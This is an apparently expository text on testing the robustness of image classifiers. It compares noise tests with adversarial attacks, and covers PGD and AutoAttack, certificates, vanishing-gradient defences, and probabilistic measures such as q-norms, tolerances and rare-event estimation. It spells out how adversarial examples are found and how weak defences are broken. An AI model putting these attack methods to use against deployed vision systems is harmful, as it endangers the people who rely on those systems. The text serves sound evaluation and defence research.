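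Strong noise may hide the object. It also tests the decision boundary far from the clean image, so a conclusion about nearby errors depends on the boundary staying flat over the whole distance.

Both groups' results suggest that if a model makes errors in noise, a tester can expect an attack to find errors much closer to the clean input. If the model makes few or no errors in noise, the tester has learned little about attacks, because a change too small for anyone to notice could still cause an error even when the error rate in noise is too small to measure.

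The two groups disagree about whether improving robustness to noise also improves robustness to adversarial attacks, and vice versa. Ford and colleagues argue that improving either should improve the other, and found that adversarial training made their CIFAR-10 network perform better on noisy images. They recommend testing with noise as a quick check on proposed defences. Sutton and colleagues found that training with noise left most images open to attack, and conclude that developers need adversarial training instead.

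Both findings are consistent with the formula. With σ = 0.1, doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.47 lowers the error rate in noise from 1% to about two in a million. But cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.37. Better adversarial robustness therefore greatly improves accuracy in noise, but the reverse effect is small. Sutton and colleagues' measure would miss much of that small gain in robustness, because it counts an image as open to attack whether the change needed is 0.2 or 4.

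A result for a simpler model is less favourable to Ford and colleagues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers linear regression with normally distributed inputs. As the number of inputs grows, the performance lost by making the model robust to nearly all random perturbations shrinks to zero, while the performance lost by making it robust to adversarial ones does not. In that setting, a developer could reach almost the best possible average under perturbation without having solved the adversarial problem.

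### When the boundary is not flat

The clearest exception to the flat picture comes from Ford and colleagues' own tests. They examined a well-known network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It does resist small changes, but it does worse than an ordinary network under most kinds of random change:

| Test on MNIST | Ordinary network | Attack-resistant network |
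|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3) | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise (random black pixels) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise limited to the 100 main patterns in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random small shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network seems to have learned to turn each pixel into plain black or white before using it. This works for MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to one or the other. A small change to a pixel then has no effect, but a change that crosses the threshold flips the pixel completely. If the threshold is halfway, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 turns about 5% of the black pixels white. The decision boundary is far away in the directions that a small attack can use, but the noise still crosses it often, so the network did well in the adversarial test but badly on average under noise.

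The distance from a clean image to the boundary can also vary with direction. Ford and colleagues took flat slices through the space of images and coloured each point by the network's answer. In many slices, a nearly straight boundary passed close to the clean image. In one slice through a clean image and two errors produced by noise, the boundary stayed well away from the clean image, even though an attack had found an error nearby in another direction.

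Even with a flat boundary, the same distance to the nearest error can give different error rates under perturbations other than Gaussian noise, because the error rate depends on how much the perturbation varies in the direction of the boundary. In the task with vertical and horizontal lines, the nearest error is 0.028 away from every image. A random change in overall brightness with a standard deviation of 0.001 causes an error about 16% of the time, because it moves the image directly towards or away from the boundary. Sliding the line sideways moves the image a distance of about 7.5, more than 250 times as far as the nearest error, but never causes an error because the total brightness stays the same.

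Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, object to using the distance to the nearest error as a general score for how far to trust a prediction, such as when an insurer wants to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would not have changed the decision. The nearest error may require a combination of changes that measurement errors would hardly ever produce. Scher and Trügler instead model the errors that could occur in each input, draw many samples and count how often the prediction changes. They demonstrate this method on flower measurements, radar signals and forecasts of fog at an airport, and consider it suitable only for models with few inputs.

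## Running a separate test for the worst case

Random noise rarely reveals the errors closest to clean inputs, so a good average score on noisy inputs can't replace a worst-case test. Testers need a worst-case test if a person or an optimisation process can choose inputs in response to the model's answers, or if a single failure would be intolerable.

People can select for a model's errors without hostile intent. Suppose an engineer uses software to search for the bridge design that a model predicts will be strongest. The search will favour designs whose strength the model overestimates. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial errors as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

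The other reason to test the worst case separately is that random trials can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If a strong attack can't make the system fail, that is much better evidence that random events won't. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because the change it found may never occur by chance.

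### Who chooses the inputs, and what they can change

In the standard test, an attack may make only tiny changes to a photo drawn at random. Gilmer and colleagues object that this has little to do with security. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need changes that nobody can see, and found none. The attackers they did find have more freedom:

| What the attacker must respect | Example |
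|---|---|
| The content stays the same | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter, with obvious cropping |
| The input doesn't arouse suspicion | Wearing a disguise to pass a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| The input does a certain job | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers accuracy on clean inputs makes this easier.

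Ian Goodfellow, one of the group, added a partial dissent. In most uses it is too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is, so the tester should estimate how often attacks will occur. Suppose an undefended model gets 95% of clean inputs and 0% of attacked inputs right, and a defended one gets 85% and 50%. If a share t of inputs comes from attackers, the two are equally accurate when

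95(1 − t) = 85(1 − t) + 50t

which gives t = 1/6. The defence pays off only if more than one input in six is an attack. In a real comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the break-even point was 7.1%.

Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues replied the following year. They agree that tiny changes represent real attacks poorly, but argue that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. On this view, a secure model must pass the standard test, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

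A model can pass a worst-case test and still fail against attacks the test didn't include. Gilmer and colleagues experimented on the attack-resistant network for handwritten digits that Ford and colleagues later tested in noise. No one had broken it within its intended budget, but its accuracy fell to 0% when an attack could change the background pixels freely but not the digit. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries. A tester who expects real attackers should therefore decide what those attackers could change before choosing a budget.

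### The worst distribution within the budget

Adversarial accuracy may seem to have nothing to do with mismatch, because its definition starts from clean inputs. But it can also be written as the result of a test on a different distribution. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is, and let B(p, ε) contain every distribution that a tester can make from p by moving each input no farther than ε and keeping its label. Then

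average over (x, y) from p of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ] = maximum over q in B(p, ε) of [ average over (x, y) from q of L(f(x), y) ]

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives this result in a general form, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states it for classifiers. According to *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018), the result holds if the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. It therefore covers the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

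The argument has two steps:

1. In any distribution in B(p, ε), each input has moved to some point within its budget. The loss there can't exceed the highest loss within the budget, so the right side is never larger than the left.
2. Moving every input to the point where its loss is highest produces a distribution in B(p, ε) whose average loss equals the left side.

Suppose a model classifies nine of ten photos correctly, but three of those nine can be perturbed within the budget so that the model misclassifies them. Its adversarial accuracy is 60%. If the tester replaces those three photos with their misclassified versions and leaves the rest alone, accuracy on the resulting set is also 60%, and no other set within the budget gives a lower score.

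Adversarial accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any distribution within the perturbation budget. If a model's true adversarial accuracy at 4/255 is 60%, its average accuracy will be at least 60% under every random, label-preserving perturbation that stays within 4/255, however often each change occurs. This guarantee doesn't cover fog, which exceeds the budget. It also doesn't cover a winter in which a car-park camera takes more pictures in the dark, because small changes can't turn a daylight photo into a night one.

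The worst distribution depends on the model. Gilmer and colleagues note that any procedure that ignores the model produces a fixed distribution, which a developer can sample and train on. Images from an attack on last year's model are therefore just another fixed set of perturbed inputs, so the tester has to run the attack again on the new model.

The budget in the formula applies to each input separately. If a limit of 1 applied instead to the average distance across ten photos, one photo could move a distance of 10 while the other nine stayed unchanged. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves that a limit on the average distance allows a loss at least as high as the same limit on every input.

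### Attacking an image classifier

A worst-case test of an image classifier goes roughly as follows:

1. Write down what may change and by how much, and what counts as a failure. For a malware detector, only harmful files that pass as harmless may matter.
2. Decide what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming full knowledge of the model and its defence, since developers can't count on keeping a design secret. The attacker need not know random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input.
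3. Measure clean accuracy.
4. Search for an error near each correctly classified image, from several random starting points.
5. Repeat the search with different kinds of attack, and count an image as right only if it survives all of them.
6. Study how the defence works, design an attack against it, and run that too.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes one step of it as

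xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each colour value. The attack moves each value by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With a budget of 8 colour steps and α = 2, a value that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four updates but can't go higher.

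Durgule attacked networks trained on pictures of clothes, using 20 steps and three random starts for each image. Networks with very different accuracy under attack had similar curves of average loss during the attack. A tester therefore can't judge robustness from these curves and has to count the errors the network makes under attack.

Different attacks miss different errors. If a model gets 60% of images right under one attack and 58% under another, the share it gets right under both could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the same images the attacks fool. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models when they introduced it in 2020, and accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, often by more than 10 points.

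A good standard set of attacks can still fail against a new kind of defence. For example, if the defence resizes each image at random, the attack should average its gradients over many random sizes. Talluri describes a recent case in which developers used image generators to clean inputs before classifying them. These defences looked strong in tests that used too few random draws and computed gradients wrongly. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors, the measured robustness collapsed.

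### Upper and lower limits

Because an attack can miss errors, accuracy under attack is only an upper limit. Certificates give a lower one. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's right answer for a given input, so

share of inputs with a certificate ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and how close it comes depends on the attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) therefore treats accuracy under any fixed attack as a substitute for worst-case accuracy, useful only if the attack is likely to find the model's errors.

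One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever 3u − 2v is positive, and an image has u = 0.5 and v = 0.4. With a budget of 0.1 for each value, u is at least 0.4 and v is at most 0.5, so 3u − 2v is at least 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, and no change within the budget can make it negative. In a deep network, software repeats this calculation for every layer. The ranges soon become too wide because they allow combinations of values that can't occur, so a safe image may not get a certificate.

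Randomised smoothing is another way. It replaces the model with a vote: the software adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, and the most common answer wins. If a share s of all possible noisy copies gets the right answer, and s is above one half, no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(s)

can alter the outcome of the vote. With σ = 0.25 and s = 99%, that distance is 0.58. The formula is the same as the one for the distance to a flat boundary, but here it is a guarantee, and it applies to the vote and not to the original model. The tester has to estimate s from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level.

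Training a network for certification can lower its accuracy on clean inputs. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 for a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network trained for certification by ranges got 35.94% of clean pictures right, while one trained on attacked pictures, without certificates, got 84.22%. Carlini and colleagues note that a certificate covers only the inputs the tester checked, not new ones that users submit. Verification software can also be wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying networks.

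### When the gradients vanish

Attacks most often fail because the defence removes the gradient they follow. Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives it. Values of 109, 110 and 111 all become 96, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and PGD stays where it started. The tester then reports high accuracy under attack. But raising the value from 111 to 113 makes the network receive 128 instead of 96, which turns a change of 2 into a change of 32. The inputs that cause errors may be as close to the original as they were without the defence, or closer.

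Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three later papers showed to be less robust than their developers had reported. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet classifiers on images with Gaussian noise. These included rounding colour values, JPEG compression, removing noise and resizing images at random, and earlier work had shown that they merely made gradients vanish. None improved accuracy on the noisy images, although training with noise did. Measuring accuracy in noise doesn't require gradients, so a defence can't pass that test by making them vanish.

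A defence that brings no gain in noise deserves suspicion, but the check can give a false alarm. The attack-resistant digit network really did withstand small changes, and it did worse in noise than an ordinary network. Carlini and colleagues list further checks on the attack itself:

- A larger budget should lower accuracy, and a very large one should lower it to the level of guessing.
- An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one.
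- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't, on nearly every image and not just on average.
- It should also beat 10,000 or more random changes of the same size.
- Errors found on a similar, undefended model should fool the defended one less often than a direct attack does.

If an attacker with less information does better than one with more, this suggests that the better-informed attacker's search is failing, because it could have copied the other's method. Passing every check still doesn't prove that the attack found the smallest changes that cause errors.

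### Other norms and other budgets

Most published scores for defended classifiers come from tests that limit the largest change to any single colour value. A model may resist such changes and still fail when an attack changes a few values a lot, which other norms (ways of measuring the size of a change) allow. The ℓ1 norm, for example, adds up the changes to all the values. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 budget of 10 lets an attack move ten colour values from minimum to maximum, or change all 3,072 by less than one step each.

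Talluri's Auto-ART software tests a model against attacks under several norms and against spatial and other changes. Talluri applied it to ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all defended against changes of up to 8/255 per value. Their average accuracy over all the kinds of change was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy under the attack they were defended against, and their accuracy under the most harmful kind was 23.5 points lower. ℓ1 attacks did the most damage. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 23.5 as the gap between the average and the worst, which is 11.2.)

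The size of these drops depends on the budgets, since nothing determines which ℓ1 budget is equivalent to 8/255. The worst-norm figure may also understate the drop, because it uses the single most harmful norm for each model, and a real attacker could choose a different norm for each image. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

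Auto-ART's warning for hidden gradients is less convincing. Its main signal is a large average gradient, but the usual fault makes gradients vanish. The two models it flagged were simply the two least robust of the ten. The studies Talluri reviews show that, for language models too, active search finds failures that fixed sets of prompts miss.

A single budget can mislead as much as a single norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use attacks that look for the smallest harmful change to each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found, then for every budget ε

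accuracy under attack at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

One run thus gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Suppose a model gets one of five unperturbed images wrong, and the smallest changes that make it get the others wrong are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Its accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 20% at 1. Two models' curves can cross, so which model is better can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget in AutoAttack's Euclidean ranking for CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

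They also built combinations of attacks for a fixed amount of computing. Starting with no attacks, their software repeatedly gives more computing to whichever attack brings the largest improvement for the computing it uses. On 13 defences held back for testing, the combination for perturbations limited by Euclidean distance matched or beat AutoAttack on 12, using 4,000 passes through the model where AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under the usual limit on each colour value, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13, so AutoAttack is still worth running there.

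Scionis and colleagues judge a combination by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks in their pool. This shows whether a test that uses less compute loses much compared with the full pool, but it doesn't reveal errors that every attack in the pool misses. They also propose a single ranking that summarises the curves over all budgets, but a tester who knows the attacker's budget should read the curves at that budget instead.

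### Still an average over inputs

Adversarial accuracy takes the worst change to each input but then averages over inputs. Jung and Szyller object that a score of 90% says nothing about the inputs that are easiest to attack. To find weak spots, they plant canaries, which are deliberately mislabelled training images:

1. They train an ordinary reference model and compute m(x), the gap between its score for an image's correct label and its score for the runner-up.
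2. They choose the images with the lowest m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁. The second term estimates how much a change within the budget ε could shrink the gap.
3. They replace the correct labels of these images, 1% of the training set, with the runner-up labels and train the defended model.
4. For each canary whose wrong label the model has learned, they search for a change within the budget that brings back the correct label.

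With a standard defence on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the learned canaries, while an attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. Across three defences with similar adversarial accuracy, between about 50% and 53%, the success rate on canaries ranged from 64% to 91%.

The two success rates measure different things because an attack on an ordinary image pushes the model away from the correct answer, while the search on a canary pushes it back towards an answer that similar, correctly labelled images support. With another defence, the search succeeded for 54% of canaries chosen at random and 64% of those chosen by the formula, compared with about 39% for attacks on ordinary images. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the wrong labels rather than from finding especially weak inputs. The audit still shows that defences with similar scores can behave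 differently near hard examples. It found no certificate violations, although certified distances were much shorter for canaries, averaging 0.061 under randomised smoothing compared with 0.449 for ordinary images.

A more direct approach is to search for the worst input of all. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, use programs that turn between 13 and 69 numbers into a simple 3D scene with a known right answer. The numbers control such things as the lighting, the shape of the room and the position of the furniture. The programs keep the important object visible, so that every scene has an answer that a model could work out. Search software then varies the numbers to find

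maximum over all scenes u of L(f(xᵤ), yᵤ)

where xᵤ is the picture of scene u and yᵤ its right answer. There is no average in this formula and no original photo that the scene must resemble.

Nugent and Deng tested SAM 3, a current model that marks objects in pictures, on a simple and a more complex set of scenes with chairs. In each set, the search found a scene with an error more than 270 times the median in up to a million tries. Such a ratio can be large just because the median error is tiny. The result for SAM 3D Body, which estimates human poses, is easier to interpret. Its joint error was more than a metre in its worst scene. Some of the failures occurred in scenes that look easy to a person.

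Even this search gives only a lower bound on the worst error. Random sampling would eventually come close to the true maximum, but it could need arbitrarily many samples, and the results don't show when the search has finished. Nugent and Deng therefore use several search methods, give every model the same number of tries, and also test each model they trained on the worst scenes found for the others. They compare models only by the worst error this procedure finds.

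## Measures between the average and the worst case

A model may fail on one in a million random perturbations of one photo and on one in three of another. A worst-case test counts both photos as failures if an attack finds the errors, although chance would almost never produce the first. An average doesn't show whether errors are spread thinly over all photos or concentrated on a few. Rice and colleagues report the complaint that worst-case tests focus "too much" on the worst case and that average-case tests are "not robust enough". Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, also argue that practical networks are unlikely to meet a worst-case standard and that most inputs they receive in use don't come from an adversary. Several measures therefore give rare failures more weight than the average does and less than the worst case does.

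### Four measures on the same three photos

Let m(x) be the share of random perturbations of input x that make the model's answer wrong. Suppose m(x) is 0, 0.001 and 0.3 for three photos, and that no perturbation causes an error on the first. The average error is 10.0%, nearly all of it from the third photo. The worst-case error is 66.7%, because some perturbations cause errors on the second photo as well as the third.

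Rice and colleagues use the q-norm of the loss. If L(δ) is the loss under perturbation δ, then

‖L‖_q = (average over δ of L(δ)^q)^(1/q)

When q = 1, the norm is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and the norm approaches the maximum loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the norm for input x is m(x)^(1/q).

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance ρ and count the inputs that exceed it:

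failure share at ρ = share of inputs with m(x) > ρ

A tester can also ask how likely at least one failure is when the model meets k independent perturbations of the same input. The chance of k right answers in a row is (1 − m(x))^k, so

any failure in k draws = average over inputs of 1 − (1 − m(x))^k

The remaining measure is the error rate of each input by itself, estimated by methods that still work when it is tiny. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write it as

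m(x) = P(s(x + δ) ≥ 0)

where s is the model's highest score for a wrong answer minus its score for the right one.

| Measure | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, m(x) | 0% | 0.1% | 30% | 10.0% |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 0% | 50.1% | 88.7% | 46.3% |
| q-norm, q = 100 | 0% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 64.0% |
| Error rate above ρ = 0.01 | no | no | yes | 33.3% |
| Any failure in 100 draws | 0% | 9.5% | almost 100% | 36.5% |
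| Worst case | no | yes | yes | 66.7% |

The any-failure formula needs each photo's own error rate. Using the average of 10.0% instead raises the result from 36.5% to more than 99.9%, which is the probability of at least one error in 100 uses if each use also picks one of the three photos at random.

This measure is also easy to underestimate from a sample. Suppose one of 200 perturbed copies of a photo fails, and k is 100. Putting the observed rate of 1/200 into the formula gives 39%, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average. An unbiased estimate is the chance that 100 copies chosen at random from the 200 include the failed one, which is 50%.

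### Why large q needs path sampling

Plain sampling fails for large q because the norm then depends on perturbations that a random sample will probably miss. Suppose one perturbation in 10,000 gives a loss of 10 and all the others give 0.1. The average loss is 0.101, but the norm at q = 100 is

(0.0001 × 10¹⁰⁰)^(1/100) = 9.12

A tester who draws 500 perturbations has a 95% chance of missing the harmful ones, and would then report 0.1.

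Rice and colleagues use path sampling, a method from physics and statistics that moves gradually from typical perturbations to harmful ones:

1. Draw a perturbation from the ordinary perturbation distribution, with density w(δ).
2. Raise a number t in equal steps from 0 to q. At each step, draw a perturbation from the density proportional to L(δ)^t · w(δ), which favours high losses more and more as t rises.
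3. Record the loss at each step and take the geometric mean of all the recorded losses.

To see why the geometric mean is right, let z(t) be the average of L^t under the ordinary distribution. The slope of ln z(t) equals the average of ln L under the density for that t. Since z(0) = 1, adding up the slopes from 0 to q gives ln z(q), and dividing by q gives

ln ‖L‖_q = average of ln L along the path from t = 0 to t = q

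In the example, nearly all draws have a loss of 0.1 when t is below 2 and a loss of 10 when t is above 2. With q = 100, the geometric mean is therefore 0.1^0.02 × 10^0.98 = 9.12, which is the correct value.

Sampling from these densities is the hard part. Rice and colleagues use a Markov chain, which changes the perturbation a little at a time and accepts or rejects each change according to how it affects the density. When the loss has a usable gradient, the chain follows it with some added randomness. For rotations and crops, it uses random changes instead. The chain can miss a small region of high loss if no rising slope leads there, so a short run may still give an estimate that is too low.

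Rice and colleagues ran plain sampling and path sampling for the same number of steps on CIFAR-10 images, changing each colour value by up to 0.03. The table shows the average loss of three networks, where lower is better. The columns for q = 1 and q = 10 come from path sampling.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100, plain sampling | q = 100, path sampling | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
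| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 1.153 | 2.718 | 18.142 |
| With random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 0.717 | 1.490 | 14.240 |
| On attacked pictures | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 1.411 |

The network trained on attacked pictures comes last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first at q = 100. Plain sampling would have missed the change at q = 100, where it still puts the network trained with random perturbations ahead. These are small research networks from 2021, so their order matters less today than the fact that it depends on q.

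### What q and ρ mean

Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose or interpret because it has no clear relationship to how robust a model is. The example with three photos supports their objection. At q = 10, the second photo scores 50.1%, although the model gets 999 of every 1,000 perturbed copies right. The 50.1% is not the probability of anything a user would encounter.

Rice and colleagues also found that the same q could be far from the worst case for one kind of perturbation and close to it for another. With the ordinary network and q = 1,000, the norm was 4.99 for changes to individual colour values, or 28% of the loss under attack. For flips, small rotations, crops and resizing, it was 4.89, or 87% of the highest loss found. One likely reason is that a few numbers describe a rotation and a crop, while a colour change has 3,072 separate parts, so the worst combinations of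 colour changes are far rarer.

At a tolerance of ρ = 0.01, an input passes if the model classifies at least 99% of its perturbed copies correctly. Robey and colleagues applied this test to networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, perturbing each colour value by a uniform random amount of up to 8/255. The three middle columns show the share of images that passed.

| Training | Average accuracy | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.01 | Accuracy under attack |
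|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.31% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On pictures attacked with PGD | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| To lower the q-norm | 84.41% | 79.50% | 77.96% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.77% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The ordinary network does better than the one trained on attacked pictures on average and at the two looser tolerances, but worse at ρ = 0.01. Robey and colleagues' method, which focuses on the most harmful random perturbations, does best at every tolerance but worst of the four under attack. *PRBench* later found a similar trade-off between training methods.

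A sharp threshold misses changes in error rate that don't cross it. In the example, the failure share stays at 33.3% if the third photo's error rate rises from 30% to 100%, although users would notice the difference. The same is true if the second photo's error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. One remedy is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that Robey and colleagues use in training and also plot as a test score. It averages the loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations. With a loss of 0 or 1, it equals m(x)/ρ, capped at 1, so at ρ = 0.01 the three photos score 0%, 10% and 100%, an average of 36.7%.

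A tester working from a sample can also easily misjudge inputs near the threshold. Suppose the tester draws 100 perturbations of each photo and passes the photo if the model makes at most one error. A photo with a true error rate of 2%, twice the tolerance, passes 40% of the time.

In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) construct a set of very simple classifiers for any tolerance below 1 and any number of training examples. One classifier in the set has a failure share of zero, but any training method that has to pick from the set has, on some distribution of inputs, at least a one-in-seven chance of picking one with a failure share above 12.5%. A low failure share on the training inputs therefore does not guarantee a low one on new inputs, even with simple classifiers. They also prove that this problem disappears for measures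 that change gradually with the error rate, such as the any-failure measure with a fixed k.

### Estimating very small error rates

Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes many more samples than finding one. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on engineering reliability, gives the usual rule that estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes about 10ʳ⁺² plain samples. The rule follows from the standard error, which is about 1/√(nm) of the true value for n draws and an error rate m. Reducing it to a tenth of the true value requires about 100 observed failures. At an error rate of one in ten million, the tester would have to run the model about a billion times for a single input.

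Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which turns one rare event into a chain of common ones. It relies on the score s, which is negative when the answer is right and rises towards zero as the model comes closer to an error:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, and set the level to the lowest score among them.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
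4. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. This spreads the copies out, so that they are no longer duplicates.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, where the answer becomes wrong.

The estimated error rate is the product of the shares kept at each level. If six levels each keep a tenth and 30% of the last set are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷.

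One test of splitting used a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties of the network, and exact verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172 and typically took about 3 seconds per run, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Both methods correctly estimated a violation rate of zero for the other 328 properties. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on an image network with about two million parameters, at error rates high enough for plain sampling to measure.

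An estimated error rate can reveal changes that a yes-or-no test misses. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. After about 20 rounds, its error rate under random changes of up to 0.3 began to rise, even though it was still being trained for robustness.

The method's estimate can be biased if each round has too few random steps, because the copies stay too similar. If no error exists, the levels approach zero without reaching it, so the software has to stop at a minimum probability and report zero. In the digit experiment that minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A reported zero therefore means that errors are too rare to matter by chance, not that they are impossible. The tester also needs a score that shows how close the model is to an error. A language model that returns only text doesn't provide one, and for a typo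 test the tester would have to invent both the score and the small random steps.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) define robustness as one minus Webb and colleagues' probability, and derive a lower bound on it that is easier to compute during training.

### Choosing k or ρ from the expected use

The right measure depends on how much harm repeated errors do. If every wrong answer does the same harm, the ordinary average is enough. If the first error does all the damage, the any-failure measure fits better, with k set to the number of times the model will receive the same input under fresh perturbations. If the tester wants to know how many inputs the model handles reliably, the failure share at ρ measures this.

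Suppose a car-park camera photographs each parked car 100 times, and a single misreading triggers a fine. Then k is 100. If the owner accepts at most a 1% chance of a wrong fine for any car, the tolerance has to satisfy

1 − (1 − ρ)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01, so ρ ≈ 0.0001

For small risks, ρ is roughly the acceptable risk divided by k. The strictest tolerance Robey and colleagues used, 0.01, would allow a 63% chance of a wrong fine. Although ρ has a clear meaning, they chose its value for training their own networks by cross-validation, not from any intended use.

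Checking a strict tolerance takes many draws. By the 3/n rule, showing that one photo's error rate is below 0.0001 requires about 30,000 draws without a failure. The tester can do this for a few important inputs, or use splitting if the model provides scores.

The formula also assumes that the k perturbations are independent. If the car stands in the same fog all day, the model will tend to get the 100 pictures right or wrong together. In the extreme case where they all share one perturbation, the chance of at least one failure is m(x), which for the third photo is 30% instead of almost 100%. A tester who doesn't know how strongly the pictures are related can report both figures as limits.

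Zhao recommends starting from the whole system and working back to the model. Engineers count failures per demand for an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when called on, and per unit of time for flight control, which runs continuously. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 set acceptable limits according to how critical the system is. The model may be allowed more errors than the system if a second sensor or a person would catch them. In the car park example, ρ could be larger if a clerk checked every fine and didn't tend to misread the same pictures as the model.

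### All four depend on the perturbation distribution

These measures all start from m(x) or from the losses under random perturbations, so they change when the tester draws the perturbations from a different distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how large the change can be by keeping the budget at 16/255 per colour value and varying only the distribution within it. They learned one of the distributions by having software adjust a mixture of seven bell-shaped distributions, using each picture and its label, to cause as many errors as it could. The table gives the network's accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, counting only those it had classified correctly when clean.

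| Perturbations | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Learned distribution | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ResNet-18 looks better under both standard kinds of noise, but ResNet-50 looks better by more than ten points under the learned distribution. A tester who used only uniform noise would not have discovered this reversal by choosing a different ρ or k.

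Wang and colleagues present the learned figure as a cautious estimate for testers who don't know the real distribution, but it is higher than the true minimum because the software did not find the most harmful distribution. A distribution that can use both the picture and its label should be able to do at least as much harm as one that can use only the label, yet the label-only version gave ResNet-18 a lower score, 64.9%. If any distribution within the budget were allowed, the minimum would again be adversarial accuracy.

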